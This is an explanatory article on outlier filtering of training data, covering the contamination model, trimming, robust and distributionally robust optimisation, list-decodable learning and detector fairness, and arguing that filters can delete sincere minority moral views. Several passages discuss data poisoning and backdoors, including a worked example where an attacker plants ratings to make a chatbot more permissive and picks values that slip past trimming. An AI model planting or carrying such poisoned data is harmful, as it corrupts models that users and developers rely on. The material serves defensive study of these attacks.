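# Statistical outlier filtering of training data and the risk of discarding minority values

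## What outlier filters do and how legitimate data gets caught

Developers use outlier filtering to remove unusual items from a dataset before training a model on it. An outlier is a data point that lies far from most of the dataset by some chosen measure, whether or not it is wrong. Developers filter mainly because mislabelled and garbled items make models worse, and because a saboteur can plant items in training data to change how the finished model behaves, an attack called poisoning. Both kinds of bad data tend to look unusual next to the rest, but so does much legitimate data, particularly when it comes from few people.

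A filter that discards rare answers can remove sincere moral views along with mistakes. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 90% of 3,605 American adults said married people having an affair was morally wrong, 7% said it was not a moral issue and 2% said it was morally acceptable. If a company asked a few hundred Americans the same question to teach a chatbot about ethics, and discarded any answer given by fewer than 5% of raters, it would remove every "morally acceptable" answer. Some of those would be misclicks and others would be considered, sincere answers, but the rule can't distinguish them because it only uses the number of raters who gave each answer. In the same survey, 22% of Germans chose "morally acceptable", so the rule would have kept that answer if the company had recruited Germans.

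### The procedure

Most filters follow the same steps, whatever the data.

1. Choose an anomaly score, a number that stands for how unusual an item is.
2. Compute the score for every item in the dataset.
3. Set a threshold. It can be a fixed value of the score or a fixed share of the data, say the most extreme 2%; statisticians call the second practice trimming.
4. Delete everything past the threshold and train on what remains.

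Developers largely determine what an outlier filter removes when they choose its score and threshold. Removing a fixed share is somewhat suspect, because trimming 2% removes 2% of the data however many errors the dataset contains.

### The contamination model

The usual justification for all this is the contamination model, which John Tukey and Peter Huber introduced in the early 1960s and which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) still treats as the standard way to think about the problem. The data come from a mixture:

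(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution that the statistician wants to learn about. Q can be any other distribution, including one that an attacker designs. Each data point comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and nobody can observe which distribution it came from.

Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues explain in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) that the aim is to draw conclusions about the dominant part of the mixture while filtering out the abnormal noise that the minority part may contribute. They list gross errors, uneven data quality and mixed populations among the sources of this noise. Mixed populations are an odd inclusion, because two groups of people who differ make a mixed population without either group being a mistake.

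The formula applies whether or not Q is bad data. It fits a town where a tenth of the residents hold a different view as well as it fits a batch of measurements in which a tenth came from broken instruments. The assumption that everything outside P is unwanted comes from the decision to estimate P alone. That decision is sound for the weight of a chemical sample, but the average opinion of the town is the mean of the whole mixture, (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_Q, where μ_P and μ_Q are the means of the two parts. A perfect filter returns μ_P, which is off by ε(μ_P − μ_Q). Improving the filter cannot remove this error, and a worse filter that let some of Q through at random would come closer to the town's average.

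### What different filters measure

Developers use the word "filter" for several quite different tests.

| Filter | What it measures | Where the yardstick comes from | Honest data it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the bulk | How far an item lies from the centre of the data, or from its nearest neighbours | The rest of the dataset | Correct records of a kind that seldom occurs |
| Training loss | How badly a model trained on the data predicts the item | Patterns in the same dataset | Correct items that follow a rare pattern |
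| Disagreement with other annotators | How often one person's labels differ from other people's labels for the same items | The other annotators | Sincere dissent |
| Likeness to a reference text | How closely a page resembles writing that developers picked as good, such as Wikipedia | A text chosen from outside | Good writing in another style, however common |
| Word list | Whether a page contains a forbidden word | A list that somebody wrote | Harmless uses of a listed word |

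Only distance, training loss and annotator disagreement measure how unusual an example is within the data. People often discuss reference-text filters and word lists together with outlier filters, and these can also discard the writing of small groups, but they do so because of what somebody chose as the model of good text or put on the list. A page can be typical of the web and still score badly for likeness to Wikipedia, and a word list works the same way whether one page in ten contains the word or one in a million. Collecting more text from a group can make its writing less of an outlier but won't make it more like an encyclopedia, so reference-text filters and word lists need different remedies.

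In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a filter measures how unusual a text is within the dataset or how closely it resembles some other source. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model, so the result depends on what the model was trained on. It reflects how unusual the text is within the dataset if the model was trained on that dataset, but how closely the text resembles Wikipedia if the model was trained on Wikipedia.

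An unusual label is reasonable evidence of error only where there is one right answer. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes methods that flag an item when its label is rarer than the labels of similar items, and others that flag it when a trained model confidently predicts a different label. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) says that disagreement between annotators can indicate errors "in settings where only one label can be correct". The question of whether a photograph shows a cat has one correct answer, but nobody can assume the same about whether an affair is acceptable before collecting the answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, ranked annotators by reliability scores of this kind on subjective questions, removed the lowest, and found that they were often removing dissenters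 instead of spammers.

### From mislabelled examples to poisoned ones

Machine learning researchers took the idea from regression analysis, where statisticians had long dropped points that fitted a curve badly. Brodley and Friedl (2011) describe an influential version in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999. They split the training data into four parts, trained three different learning algorithms on three of the parts, and used each algorithm to predict the labels in the fourth, repeating this until every item had a prediction from each algorithm. Their majority filter removed an item if more than half of the predictions differed from its recorded label, while their more cautious consensus filter removed it only if all of them did.

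Brodley and Friedl deliberately corrupted about 14% of the training labels in a set of satellite land-cover data. A nearest-neighbour classifier then scored 76.5% without filtering and 85.0% after the majority filter, compared with 87.3% on the original labels. But the filter also discarded a lot of good data. At the lowest noise level, it removed about 569 of 3,063 training items, although only 106 had been corrupted. More than four in five of the discarded items therefore had labels that Brodley and Friedl had not changed, though some of those labels may have been wrong from the start. They considered this loss acceptable where data is abundant, because keeping bad labels hurt accuracy more than losing good ones.

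The results were different for their data on bush fires in Australia. Each record was a day, with weather measurements and a grade from 1 (no fire) to 8 (a severe fire). With no artificial errors added, the majority filter cut the fire days from 972 to 49, but the days without fire only from 2,481 to about 2,096. It kept an average of 0.1 of the 16 days in the two most severe grades. After filtering, a decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, roughly what a classifier would score by always answering "no fire". Brodley and Friedl suspected that the weather measurements could not separate the grades, or that the grading was too subjective, so many of the discarded grades may have been unreliable. But they thought it highly unlikely that anyone had mistaken a day with a fire for a day without one. They warned that an exception to a general rule can look exactly like a wrong label,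 and left telling the two apart to future work.

Security researchers later used the same methods to defend against backdoors, which are planted patterns that make a model misbehave only when they appear in its input. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes the prevailing defence, which treats the planted items as outliers and removes them using robust statistics. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this cannot work without assumptions about the data or the attack, since a planted pattern may be indistinguishable from a rare natural one.

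The other modern use is quality control on collections too large for anyone to read, especially web text. Checking such a filter requires labels, which can also be wrong. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) found that a filter on human pose annotations for construction robotics selectively rejected one group of poses. A noise control undermined the simplest version of the audit, but other measurements supported the finding.

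### Four things with one score

An item past the threshold may be a mistake, an attack, ordinary data from a rare group, or a minority value, meaning a sincerely held moral, political or cultural judgement that most contributors do not share. The lone "acceptable" in the ratings of affairs could be a misclick, one of a batch submitted by someone trying to make the chatbot more morally permissive, or a considered opinion. The filter gives it the same score and treats it the same way in each case. Annotation researchers have tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators to explain their labels and then check them, but *VariErr NLI* (2024), which introduced a dataset for this purpose, says the field still lacks a theory for distinguishing the two.

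Ordinary data from a rare group need not involve anyone's opinion. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with rare data of this kind. It uses a filter that protects privacy by removing training items that a model is likely to memorise, so that an outsider cannot work out whether a particular item was in the training data. The experiment applied the filter to images of handwritten digits in which most even digits were red and most odd digits were blue. A small remainder had the opposite colour, but these were still valid examples of their digits.

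When 99.5% of the digits had the usual colour for their class, the filter removed all the rare-coloured digits and about 1% of the others. At 95%, it removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the rare-coloured digits. At 75%, it removed 3–4% of them, against about 1% of the majority. Modi and colleagues describe the effect as mild when minority groups are large enough. Their removal rates also imply, though they do not remark on it, that the filter discarded about 1.6% of all the digits in every version of the experiment, if the two classes are about the same size. Only the split between common and rare colours changed much. A group that makes up less than 1.6% of the data can therefore be removed completely, as happened at 99.5%.

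The bias is hard to remove because models memorise rare items more, so a filter against memorisation will target rare items. Modi and colleagues planted a test item among the rare-coloured digits and measured how much an unfiltered model revealed about its presence. The measure was 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a test item in the usual colour.

### Minority groups and minority values

A minority group here is a set of data points, or the people behind them, that makes up a small share of a dataset. Its members need not hold minority values. In the Indian part of the Pew Research Center survey, 789 of the 3,545 respondents were Muslim and 2,571 were Hindu, and 59% of each group called homosexuality morally unacceptable. Deleting every Muslim respondent would leave the national figure almost unchanged. In Israel, the same deletion would change the figure noticeably, since 75% of Muslims and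 40% of Jews gave that answer. People outside minority groups can also hold minority values. In the United States, 2% of Christians and 3% of people with no religion find affairs acceptable, so a filter that spared small religious groups would not have protected these respondents.

Whether a judgement counts as a minority value depends on whose judgements are in the dataset. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports that the share of people who call homosexuality wrong is 5% in Germany and Sweden, 39% in the United States and 96% in Nigeria. A filter that removes rare judgements would delete this one from a Swedish dataset and the opposite judgement from a Nigerian dataset.

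Many people hold at least one rare view. Alqallaf and colleagues point out that if each value in a table has an independent 5% chance of being an outlier, fewer than half of the rows in a 14-column table will be free of outliers. Likewise, if people answer 14 unrelated moral questions, each with one answer that only one person in twenty chooses, about 51% will give at least one rare answer. Real opinions cluster, which lowers the figure, but a filter that removes everyone who gives a single rare answer would still remove many people whose views are mostly mainstream.

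Some datasets exclude disagreement on purpose. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 moral scenarios, to test whether language models could predict widespread moral judgements. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and kept only scenarios on which at least four in five raters agreed, or 95% of voters for stories from Reddit. This choice, which they stated openly, is defensible for a test of uncontroversial morality, but it means the collection holds little about contested questions.

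Even there, people agreed less than the labels suggest. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 scenarios afresh. The annotators agreed on the verdict 88% of the time. On the everyday scenarios, they also named the moral principles behind a verdict of "wrong", such as harm or broken promises, and the overlap between annotators was only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper uses the majority verdict as a convenient point of comparison and declines to call it moral truth. A filter that compares only verdicts can keep two people who happen to agree for different reasons and drop a third who shares the principles of one of them.

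Most of the evidence on what filters remove concerns groups, because researchers can record the colour of a digit, the apparent sex of a face or the dialect of a web page and then count how many of each survive. Datasets seldom record what their contributors believe. To conclude that a filter removed a small group's values along with its data, researchers need further evidence that the group's members judge differently from other people and that the removed data contained those judgements.

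## One small dataset under trimming, reweighting and multiple answers

Suppose 100 accounts rate how acceptable an affair is, on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighty-five people answer 3. Ten people answer 8 and mean it. The last five accounts belong to someone who wants to make a chatbot more permissive, and all five answer 10. The developer has no record of which ratings are sincere.

The mean of the 100 ratings is 3.85 and the median is 3. The 95 sincere ratings have a mean of 3.53, which is the target if the developer wants the average honest opinion. Deleting the top 5% of ratings gives exactly that mean, because the five highest ratings are the planted ones. Deleting the top 15% gives a mean of 3, and nobody could tell from the remaining data that about one honest rater in ten disagreed.

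Trimming 5% worked because the developer guessed the number of planted ratings correctly and the attacker picked the most extreme answer available. If the attacker answers 7 instead, the top 5% consists of five of the ten 8s, so the filter removes five sincere ratings and no planted ones. The remaining ratings have a mean of 3.47, slightly below the mean of 3.53 with no attack, so the attacker hasn't raised the average. A developer who checked only the average would think the filter had worked well. But the filter has removed half of the sincere minority, and half of the high ratings still in the dataset are planted.

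### Breakdown point

Statisticians compare the robustness of estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and give the two standard examples. The mean of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible, because one bad number is enough. If a typing error turned one of the 3s into 10,003, the mean would rise by 100. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

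Trimmed means fall in between. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives a breakdown point of (k + 1)/n for a mean that drops k of the n points from each end. Dropping five of the 100 ratings from each end protects against five wild values, but a sixth would remain in the mean. A scale that stops at 10 does not allow arbitrarily wild values, but *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that statisticians can adapt the definition to bounded quantities.

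If an estimate of the centre moves with the data, so that adding 1 to every rating adds 1 to the estimate, it can't withstand the corruption of half the data. Davies and Gather illustrate why with the numbers 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is large. These could be a sample near 1.5 in which someone moved half the points up by λ, or a sample near 1.5 + λ in which someone moved half the points down by λ. To withstand the corruption, the estimate would have to stay near 1.5 in the first case and near 1.5 + λ in the second, but it must be the same in both because the six numbers are the same.

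This argument doesn't depend on the moved points being wrong, so it also applies to people who sincerely hold a different view. If 51 people answer 3 and 49 answer 8, the median is 3. If two people switch from 3 to 8, the median becomes 8. A coherent group smaller than half can shift the median within the range of the majority's answers but can't pull it outside that range, however strongly the group disagrees. In the original example, everyone in the majority answered 3, so the ten 8s have no effect on the median.

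*Cellwise Outliers*, a review of robust statistics by Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), states the underlying assumption that, in the contamination model, more than half of the data must be clean. The traditional method fits a model to the majority and then looks for cases that deviate from it. The review is weak support for deleting those cases automatically, though, because Hubert and her co-authors say that outliers can also be "valuable pieces of information" that deserve a closer look.

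### A simulation in which the threshold decides

*Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2025) tests a filter on a deliberately simple dataset with three clusters of points: a majority, a minority and some obvious outliers. The filter is meant for machine learning in critical systems such as power grids, where faulty meters and lost signals corrupt a lot of data.

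The filter uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one dataset into another. The "sliced" version reduces the computation by averaging over many one-dimensional views of the data. To score a point, the filter compares the dataset without that point to the dataset without a different, randomly chosen point. If the distance between the two reaches a threshold, that counts as a vote to remove the point being scored. The filter repeats this with other random points and removes the scored point if it gets enough votes.

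The three runs of the filter used the same minority cluster but different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removed only the obvious outliers. At 0.05 it kept only the majority, and at 0.01 it kept only the points nearest the majority's centre.

The ratings behave the same way. Pallage and Lesage-Landry prove that, for the simplest form of the Wasserstein distance, the distance in each comparison is the gap between the two deleted points divided by n − 1. Comparing a 10 with a 3 therefore gives 7/99, or 0.071, and comparing an 8 with a 3 gives 5/99, or 0.051. Most comparisons are with a 3, so if the filter removes any rating that loses at least half of its votes, a threshold of 0.06 removes the five planted 10s and keeps the ten 8s, while a threshold of 0.05 removes all fifteen.

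Pallage and Lesage-Landry see this flexibility as an advantage, because developers can tune how conservative the filter is along with the model's other settings. That seems reasonable for electricity meters. With opinions, an automatic search for the lowest average error could determine whether a minority stays in the data, and a small group has little influence on an average. Filtering does not always reduce error, either. In their tests on six standard datasets, training on unfiltered data gave the lowest error on two.

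### Giving unusual points more weight

Fairness researchers often do the opposite of trimming. A model trained to minimise its average error can do very badly on a small group, because that group contributes little to the average. If developers know who belongs to the group, they can measure its error directly. Often they don't know, so they use the examples on which the model does worst as a substitute for the group and give those examples more weight.

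Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, did this with distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss is a measure of how wrong the model is on an example. DRO minimises the worst average loss that could result from reweighting the data, within a limit on how far the weights may move. In symbols, it chooses the model θ that minimises

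max over Q of E_Q[loss(θ)], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ r

where P is the original distribution, Q is a reweighted version and D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how different the two are. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, setting r = (1/α − 1)² guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the quantity that DRO minimises. Developers need a lower limit on the size of the smallest group, but they don't need to know who is in it.

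This example starts with the 95 sincere ratings, and the loss is the distance between a rating and the model's single best guess. Ordinary training on this loss returns the median, 3. For groups of at least 10%, the divergence limit r is 81. Moving all the weight onto a share p of the data gives a divergence of 1/p − 1, which is 8.5 for the ten 8s and so within the limit. The best guess must therefore minimize the larger of its losses on two populations, one all 3s and the other all 8s, which makes it 5.5, halfway between them. Nobody gave that rating, so it is fair only in that both groups are equally far from it. Models that respond differently to different inputs don't always have to compromise like this.

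With the five planted 10s added, moving all the weight onto them gives a divergence of 19, which is also within the limit. The best guess therefore rises by a full point to 6.5, halfway between 3 and 10. The same five fake ratings moved the ordinary mean by about a third of a point and did not move the median.

The method did help a small group in a more realistic test. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, varying the share in African-American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets in one of the dialects using a system, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate dissatisfied users leaving and the system retraining on those who stayed. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 0.7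 to 0.85, with a slight fall for the other dialect. However, the workers were standing in for speakers of each dialect, and the departures were simulated.

Hashimoto and colleagues recognised the conflict with outlier removal. They warned that high-loss points created by an attacker "can easily resemble a minority group" and left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to attack.

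### One formula with a dial

A single formula can produce either treatment. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced it, and Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, developed the theory further. It replaces the average loss with the tilted loss

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t × lossᵢ)]

where N is the number of examples and t is a number that the developer chooses. In training, example i gets a weight of exp(t × lossᵢ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all examples. When t is positive, a high loss means a high weight. When t is negative, a high loss means a low weight. As t approaches 0, every example gets the same weight and the formula becomes the ordinary average.

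Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of its examples and 2.0 on the other 10%.

| t | Tilted loss | Share of training weight on the high-loss tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 83% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.29 | 10% |
| −2 | 0.15 | 0.25% |

At t = 2, each high-loss example counts about 45 times as much as a low-loss one, so the model will mostly learn from the unusual tenth. At t = −2, each high-loss example counts about 1/45 as much, so the model will mostly disregard that tenth.

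Li and colleagues show that, for positive t, the formula is a form of DRO with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. At the positive extreme it minimises the largest loss, and a suitable negative value approximates a multidimensional version of the median. They recommend negative values for noisy data and positive values for fairness between groups, and report good results for both. But the developer has to decide which problem the high-loss examples represent before choosing the sign of t. The developer can't tell from the losses, because a mislabelled example and a correct example from a rare group can both have a loss of 2.0.

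### Trimming first and reweighting afterwards

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tried to answer the question that Hashimoto and colleagues had left open. Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimisation, drops a share ε of examples with the highest losses from each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. Because the selection is repeated for every batch, an example dropped early in training can return later if the model learns to predict it better.

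Zhai and colleagues first showed that outliers harm DRO in practice. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, DRO was erratic and did worse than ordinary training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 that a newly trained model predicted worst. DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining records. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, its performance collapsed. They acknowledge that their procedure may have removed some good records and kept some bad ones.

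DORO improved worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with one form of DRO and 72.2% with the matching form of DORO. On a dataset of online comments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. With another form of DRO, switching to DORO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA only from 67.8% to 68.3%, far less than the uncertainty in either figure, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless say that DORO improved both measures on all their datasets.

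On the ratings, DORO works as intended if the attacker answers 10 and the developer sets ε to 5%. It drops the planted ratings and returns 5.5, the same answer DRO gives on the sincere ratings alone. If the developer sets ε to 15%, DORO also drops the ten 8s, so reweighting can't give them more weight, and it returns 3.

The developer has to choose ε without knowing the true share of bad data. The theory requires ε to be at least that share, but a larger value removes more of the hard examples that DRO is supposed to protect. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell at larger values. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so an ε not much above the best value could remove the whole group.

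DORO also needs an estimate of the smallest group's size and, in practice, some group labels. Training doesn't use these labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to pick the best model from each run and found it very hard to pick one without them. That weakens the case for DORO where nobody knows which groups exist.

Its guarantee for the worst-off group is also weak when the group is small. The bound on that group's average loss is never lower than 3(σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the smallest group's share and σ² is a limit on the average squared loss. Without any special method, a group with share α already can't have an average loss above σ/√α, since its squared losses are part of the overall average. The theorem improves on this only if 9ε/(1 − ε) is less than α, which means ε must be below roughly α/9. For a minority of about 10%, that allows about 1% contamination, while the ratings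 have 5%.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes a related criticism of the algorithm itself, pointing out that DORO has no proof of convergence and that its filtering rule can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Zhai and colleagues showed that trimming and reweighting can work together, but their method relies on bad data having higher losses than the minority's data, and an attacker can break that assumption by answering 7.

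### Returning several answers

All the methods so far return one answer. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what is possible when the data of interest may make up less than half of the dataset. The argument about breakdown points rules out a single reliable answer, but not a short list that contains a good answer. They call this list-decodable learning and credit the idea to earlier work by Balcan and colleagues.

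The algorithm is guaranteed to return at most m candidates, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. If a share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest, m needs to be only about 1/α, or a modest power of 1/α, whatever the rest of the data looks like. This is possible because bad data that resembles the good data can't bias the estimate much, and the algorithm can separate bad data that lies far away into its own cluster with its own candidate. The error in estimating a mean grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so estimates for smaller groups are less precise.

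With α set to 10%, a suitable list for the ratings would contain values near 3 and 8. With α at 5%, it would also need a value near 10, because five ratings would be enough to count as a possible truth. Both lists include the minority's view, but a developer who sets α low enough to protect groups as small as the attack will also get the attacker's value in the list.

Someone must then choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues show that a small set of verified data is enough to make this choice, and that the number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For a faulty sensor, an engineer could take a few careful measurements and see which candidate fits. Verification is less decisive for moral ratings. The developer could rule out 10 by interviewing a few raters and confirming that they were sincere, but couldn't choose between 3 and 8 this way, because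 sincere people gave both answers. The developer would still have to decide whether to use the majority's answer, average the two or keep both. Developers face the same decision when they combine many people's preferences to train a language model.

In *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024) model the minority's situation more closely by assuming that the data contain several genuine groups. Under the older approach, an algorithm looking for the ten 8s also treats the 85 3s as outliers, which greatly exaggerates the amount of bad data. Dmitriev and colleagues count only the planted points as contamination and try to recover the centre of every genuine group.

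They also calculated how much longer the list has to be. With k real groups, a share ε of planted data and a smallest group of share w, an attacker can create about ε/w fake groups that look exactly like the smallest real one, so a list that is sure to include every real group must have at least k + ε/w entries. An attacker who planted twenty ratings instead of five could form two fake groups of ten, and the list would need four entries to cover the two real opinions. Dmitriev and colleagues' algorithm comes close to this minimum when the groups are far enough apart, and searching for small groups doesn't make it less accurate on large ones.

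### Separating contamination from heterogeneity

Other statisticians have tried to distinguish bad data from genuine differences within a population, in one case by assuming more about the bad data. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) assumes that outliers have the same spread as the good data and differ only in their averages. With this assumption, an estimate can converge on the truth as the dataset grows, which isn't possible when the contamination can take any form. But a minority with a different average opinion and the usual amount of internal disagreement also fits this description of an outlier.

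Another way is to allow for several groups from the start. *Cellwise outlier detection in heterogeneous populations* (2024) criticises earlier methods for assuming one uniform population, and looks for outlying values in data that may come from several. A cellwise method flags individual values rather than whole records. If a rater gave one strange answer in a long survey, it could discard that answer and keep the others. This would preserve much more data from people with one unusual view, but the view itself would still be lost. Hubert and colleagues describe a leading cellwise method that applies a penalty for each value it flags and, by default, must keep at least 75% of the answers to each question. It could still remove every instance of an opinion held by 10% of raters and stay within that limit.

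*Covariate Informed Identification of Heterogeneity and Outliers in Longitudinal Data* (2026) studies data that follow the same subjects over time, which makes it possible to distinguish a subject who is consistently different from a single odd observation. A few outliers can inflate the variance and so look like real heterogeneity, according to the paper, which defines heterogeneity as one uniform group plus outsiders who each behave in their own way. That definition doesn't describe ten people who agree with one another. If the developer asked everyone to rate affairs again a month later, a person who had misclicked would probably give a different answer. The ten sincere raters would probably answer 8 again, but the attacker's five accounts could just as easily repeat their 10s.

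## Outlier detectors on face photographs and tabular records

Each rating of an affair was a single number, so ratings far from the rest were easy to see. A photograph has thousands of pixel values and a census record may have 14 fields, so developers need a detector with its own definition of "unusual". Two common choices are local outlier factor and reconstruction error. Both can give a small group high scores even when nothing is wrong with its data.

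### Local outlier factor

Local outlier factor (LOF), a method from 2000, compares how crowded the data are around a record with how crowded they are around its neighbours.

1. Find the record's k nearest neighbours, where k is a number the developer chooses. The distance to the furthest of them is the record's k-distance.
2. Measure the distance from the record to each neighbour. If the neighbour's own k-distance is larger, use that instead, which keeps the scores stable where records nearly coincide.
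3. Average these distances and divide 1 by the result. This is the record's density.
4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the record's own density.

A score near 1 means that the record's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours' surroundings. A much higher score marks an outlier.

Suppose three records from a small group lie 1 unit from one another and 10 units from the nearest majority records, which lie 1 unit from their own neighbours. With k = 2, each of the three has the other two as its neighbours and scores 1. With k = 5, the group has too few records, so each record's neighbours also include three majority records. Every distance in step 2 is then 10, and the record's density is 0.1. Its neighbours' average density is (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 1)/5 = 0.64, so its score is 0.64/0.1 = 6.4.

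Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, describe a milder version of this problem in a dataset that is 75% male. If the distance measure treats people of the same sex as more alike, a man's neighbours will mostly be men close to him, while a woman's will include many men further away, so she will get a higher outlier score than an equally unusual man. They also describe how the bias can reverse if developers adjust the distance measure so that men and women mix evenly but overlook a much smaller group. The members of that group then form a tight cluster, and LOF flags too few of them.

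### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original records and the rebuilt ones. The detector then scores each record x by its own error,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. Records that the network rebuilds badly count as outliers.

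One example is a simple linear network that can keep only one number from each record of two measurements. In 95% of the records only the first measurement varies, and in the other 5% only the second does. The network will keep the first measurement, since losing it would cause errors in nearly every record. It then rebuilds the majority's records perfectly and replaces the minority's second measurement with the average, so the minority gets all the high outlier scores. If the varying measurement has variance v₁ in the majority and v₂ in the minority, the network will keep the second measurement only if 0.05v₂ is greater than 0.95v₁, which means v₂ must be more than 19 times v₁.

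The minority's small size alone doesn't cause this, because the network would rebuild the minority's records just as well if they varied along the first measurement like everyone else's.

### Face photographs

In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) tested two outlier detectors, an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, on 63,233 photographs. Deep SVDD trains a network to map every image close to a single point and scores each image by its distance from that point. About 50,000 of the photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the rest from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which also includes politicians, athletes and criminals. The photographs had 111 different tags between them, such as "male" or "wearing hat".

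For each tag, they divided the detector's flagging rate for photographs with the tag by its rate for photographs without it, and inverted any result below 1. A ratio of 2 can therefore mean that the detector flagged a group either twice as often or half as often as everyone else.

| Tag | Photographs | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | CelebA | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Chubby | CelebA | 3.0 | 1.2 |
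| Wearing hat | CelebA | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Grey hair | CelebA | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Senior | Labeled Faces | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Black | Labeled Faces | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Male | Labeled Faces | 1.1 | 1.2 |

These are mostly the striking cases. Over 70% of the ratios were below 1.2, which Livanos and Davidson count as fair. An earlier paper co-written by Davidson showed the 32 celebrity portraits that one detector scored as most abnormal and the 32 it scored as most normal. Men appeared in 20 of the abnormal portraits and 11 of the normal ones. In the larger study, the ratio for men in CelebA was only about 1.2 under either detector, so the most extreme images were a poor guide to the overall flag rates. CelebA has no tags for race, so the larger study could not check the impression, reported in the earlier paper, that the detector singled out people of colour there.

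The groups with high ratios varied greatly by detector and dataset. Livanos and Davidson say that a few groups, including people tagged "chubby", were treated unfairly in every combination, but their own figures for that tag include 1.16 and 1.09. The broader pattern in their results is more convincing. Detection was less fair when a narrower idea of normal left more ways to be abnormal. The average ratio was 1.4 for CelebA and 1.13 for the more varied Labeled Faces, and Deep SVDD, which allows only one centre of normality, was less fair than the autoencoder.

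They proposed that groups get high scores because the network cannot compress their images well, and suggested three causes: the group is under-represented, its photographs vary in irrelevant ways such as hats and backgrounds, or its tags are wrong. Poor compression had the strongest correlation with unequal flagging, followed by irrelevant variation, wrong tags and under-representation. No single property explained the results. Their combined model predicted each group's ratio from whichever property fitted it best, which makes a good fit easy to achieve, so they compared it with 10,000 sets of made-up properties that had similar correlations. None of these sets did better than the real properties for the autoencoder, and only five did for Deep SVDD. The four properties therefore seem to complement one another, though correlations can't establish that they cause the flagging.

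The detectors don't use the tags, so a wrong tag can't make them flag a photograph. It can only lead the researchers to count the photograph in the wrong group.

### Simulated records with known outliers

Real photographs don't come with a list of true errors, so an unequal flag rate could reflect a difference in quality. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, avoided this problem by simulating two groups of 1,000 records with the same proportion of true outliers, 5% or 10%, then distorting one group in four ways. They tested four detectors: LOF, an autoencoder, isolation forest and FairOD. Isolation forest splits the data at random values and flags the records that are quickly separated from the rest. FairOD is an autoencoder with extra training terms that push the groups' flag rates closer together.

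| Change to one group | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed up to 80% of its records | Flagged the larger group more | Flagged the smaller group more | Flagged the smaller group more | Little difference |
| Removed only true outliers | Over-flagged the changed group | Over-flagged the changed group | Over-flagged the changed group | Over-flagged the changed group |
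| Made its measurements noisier | More false alarms in the noisy group | More false alarms in the noisy group | More false alarms in the noisy group | More false alarms in the noisy group |
| Gave some members a random mix of the other group's features | Many more false alarms in the changed group | Slightly more | More | More |

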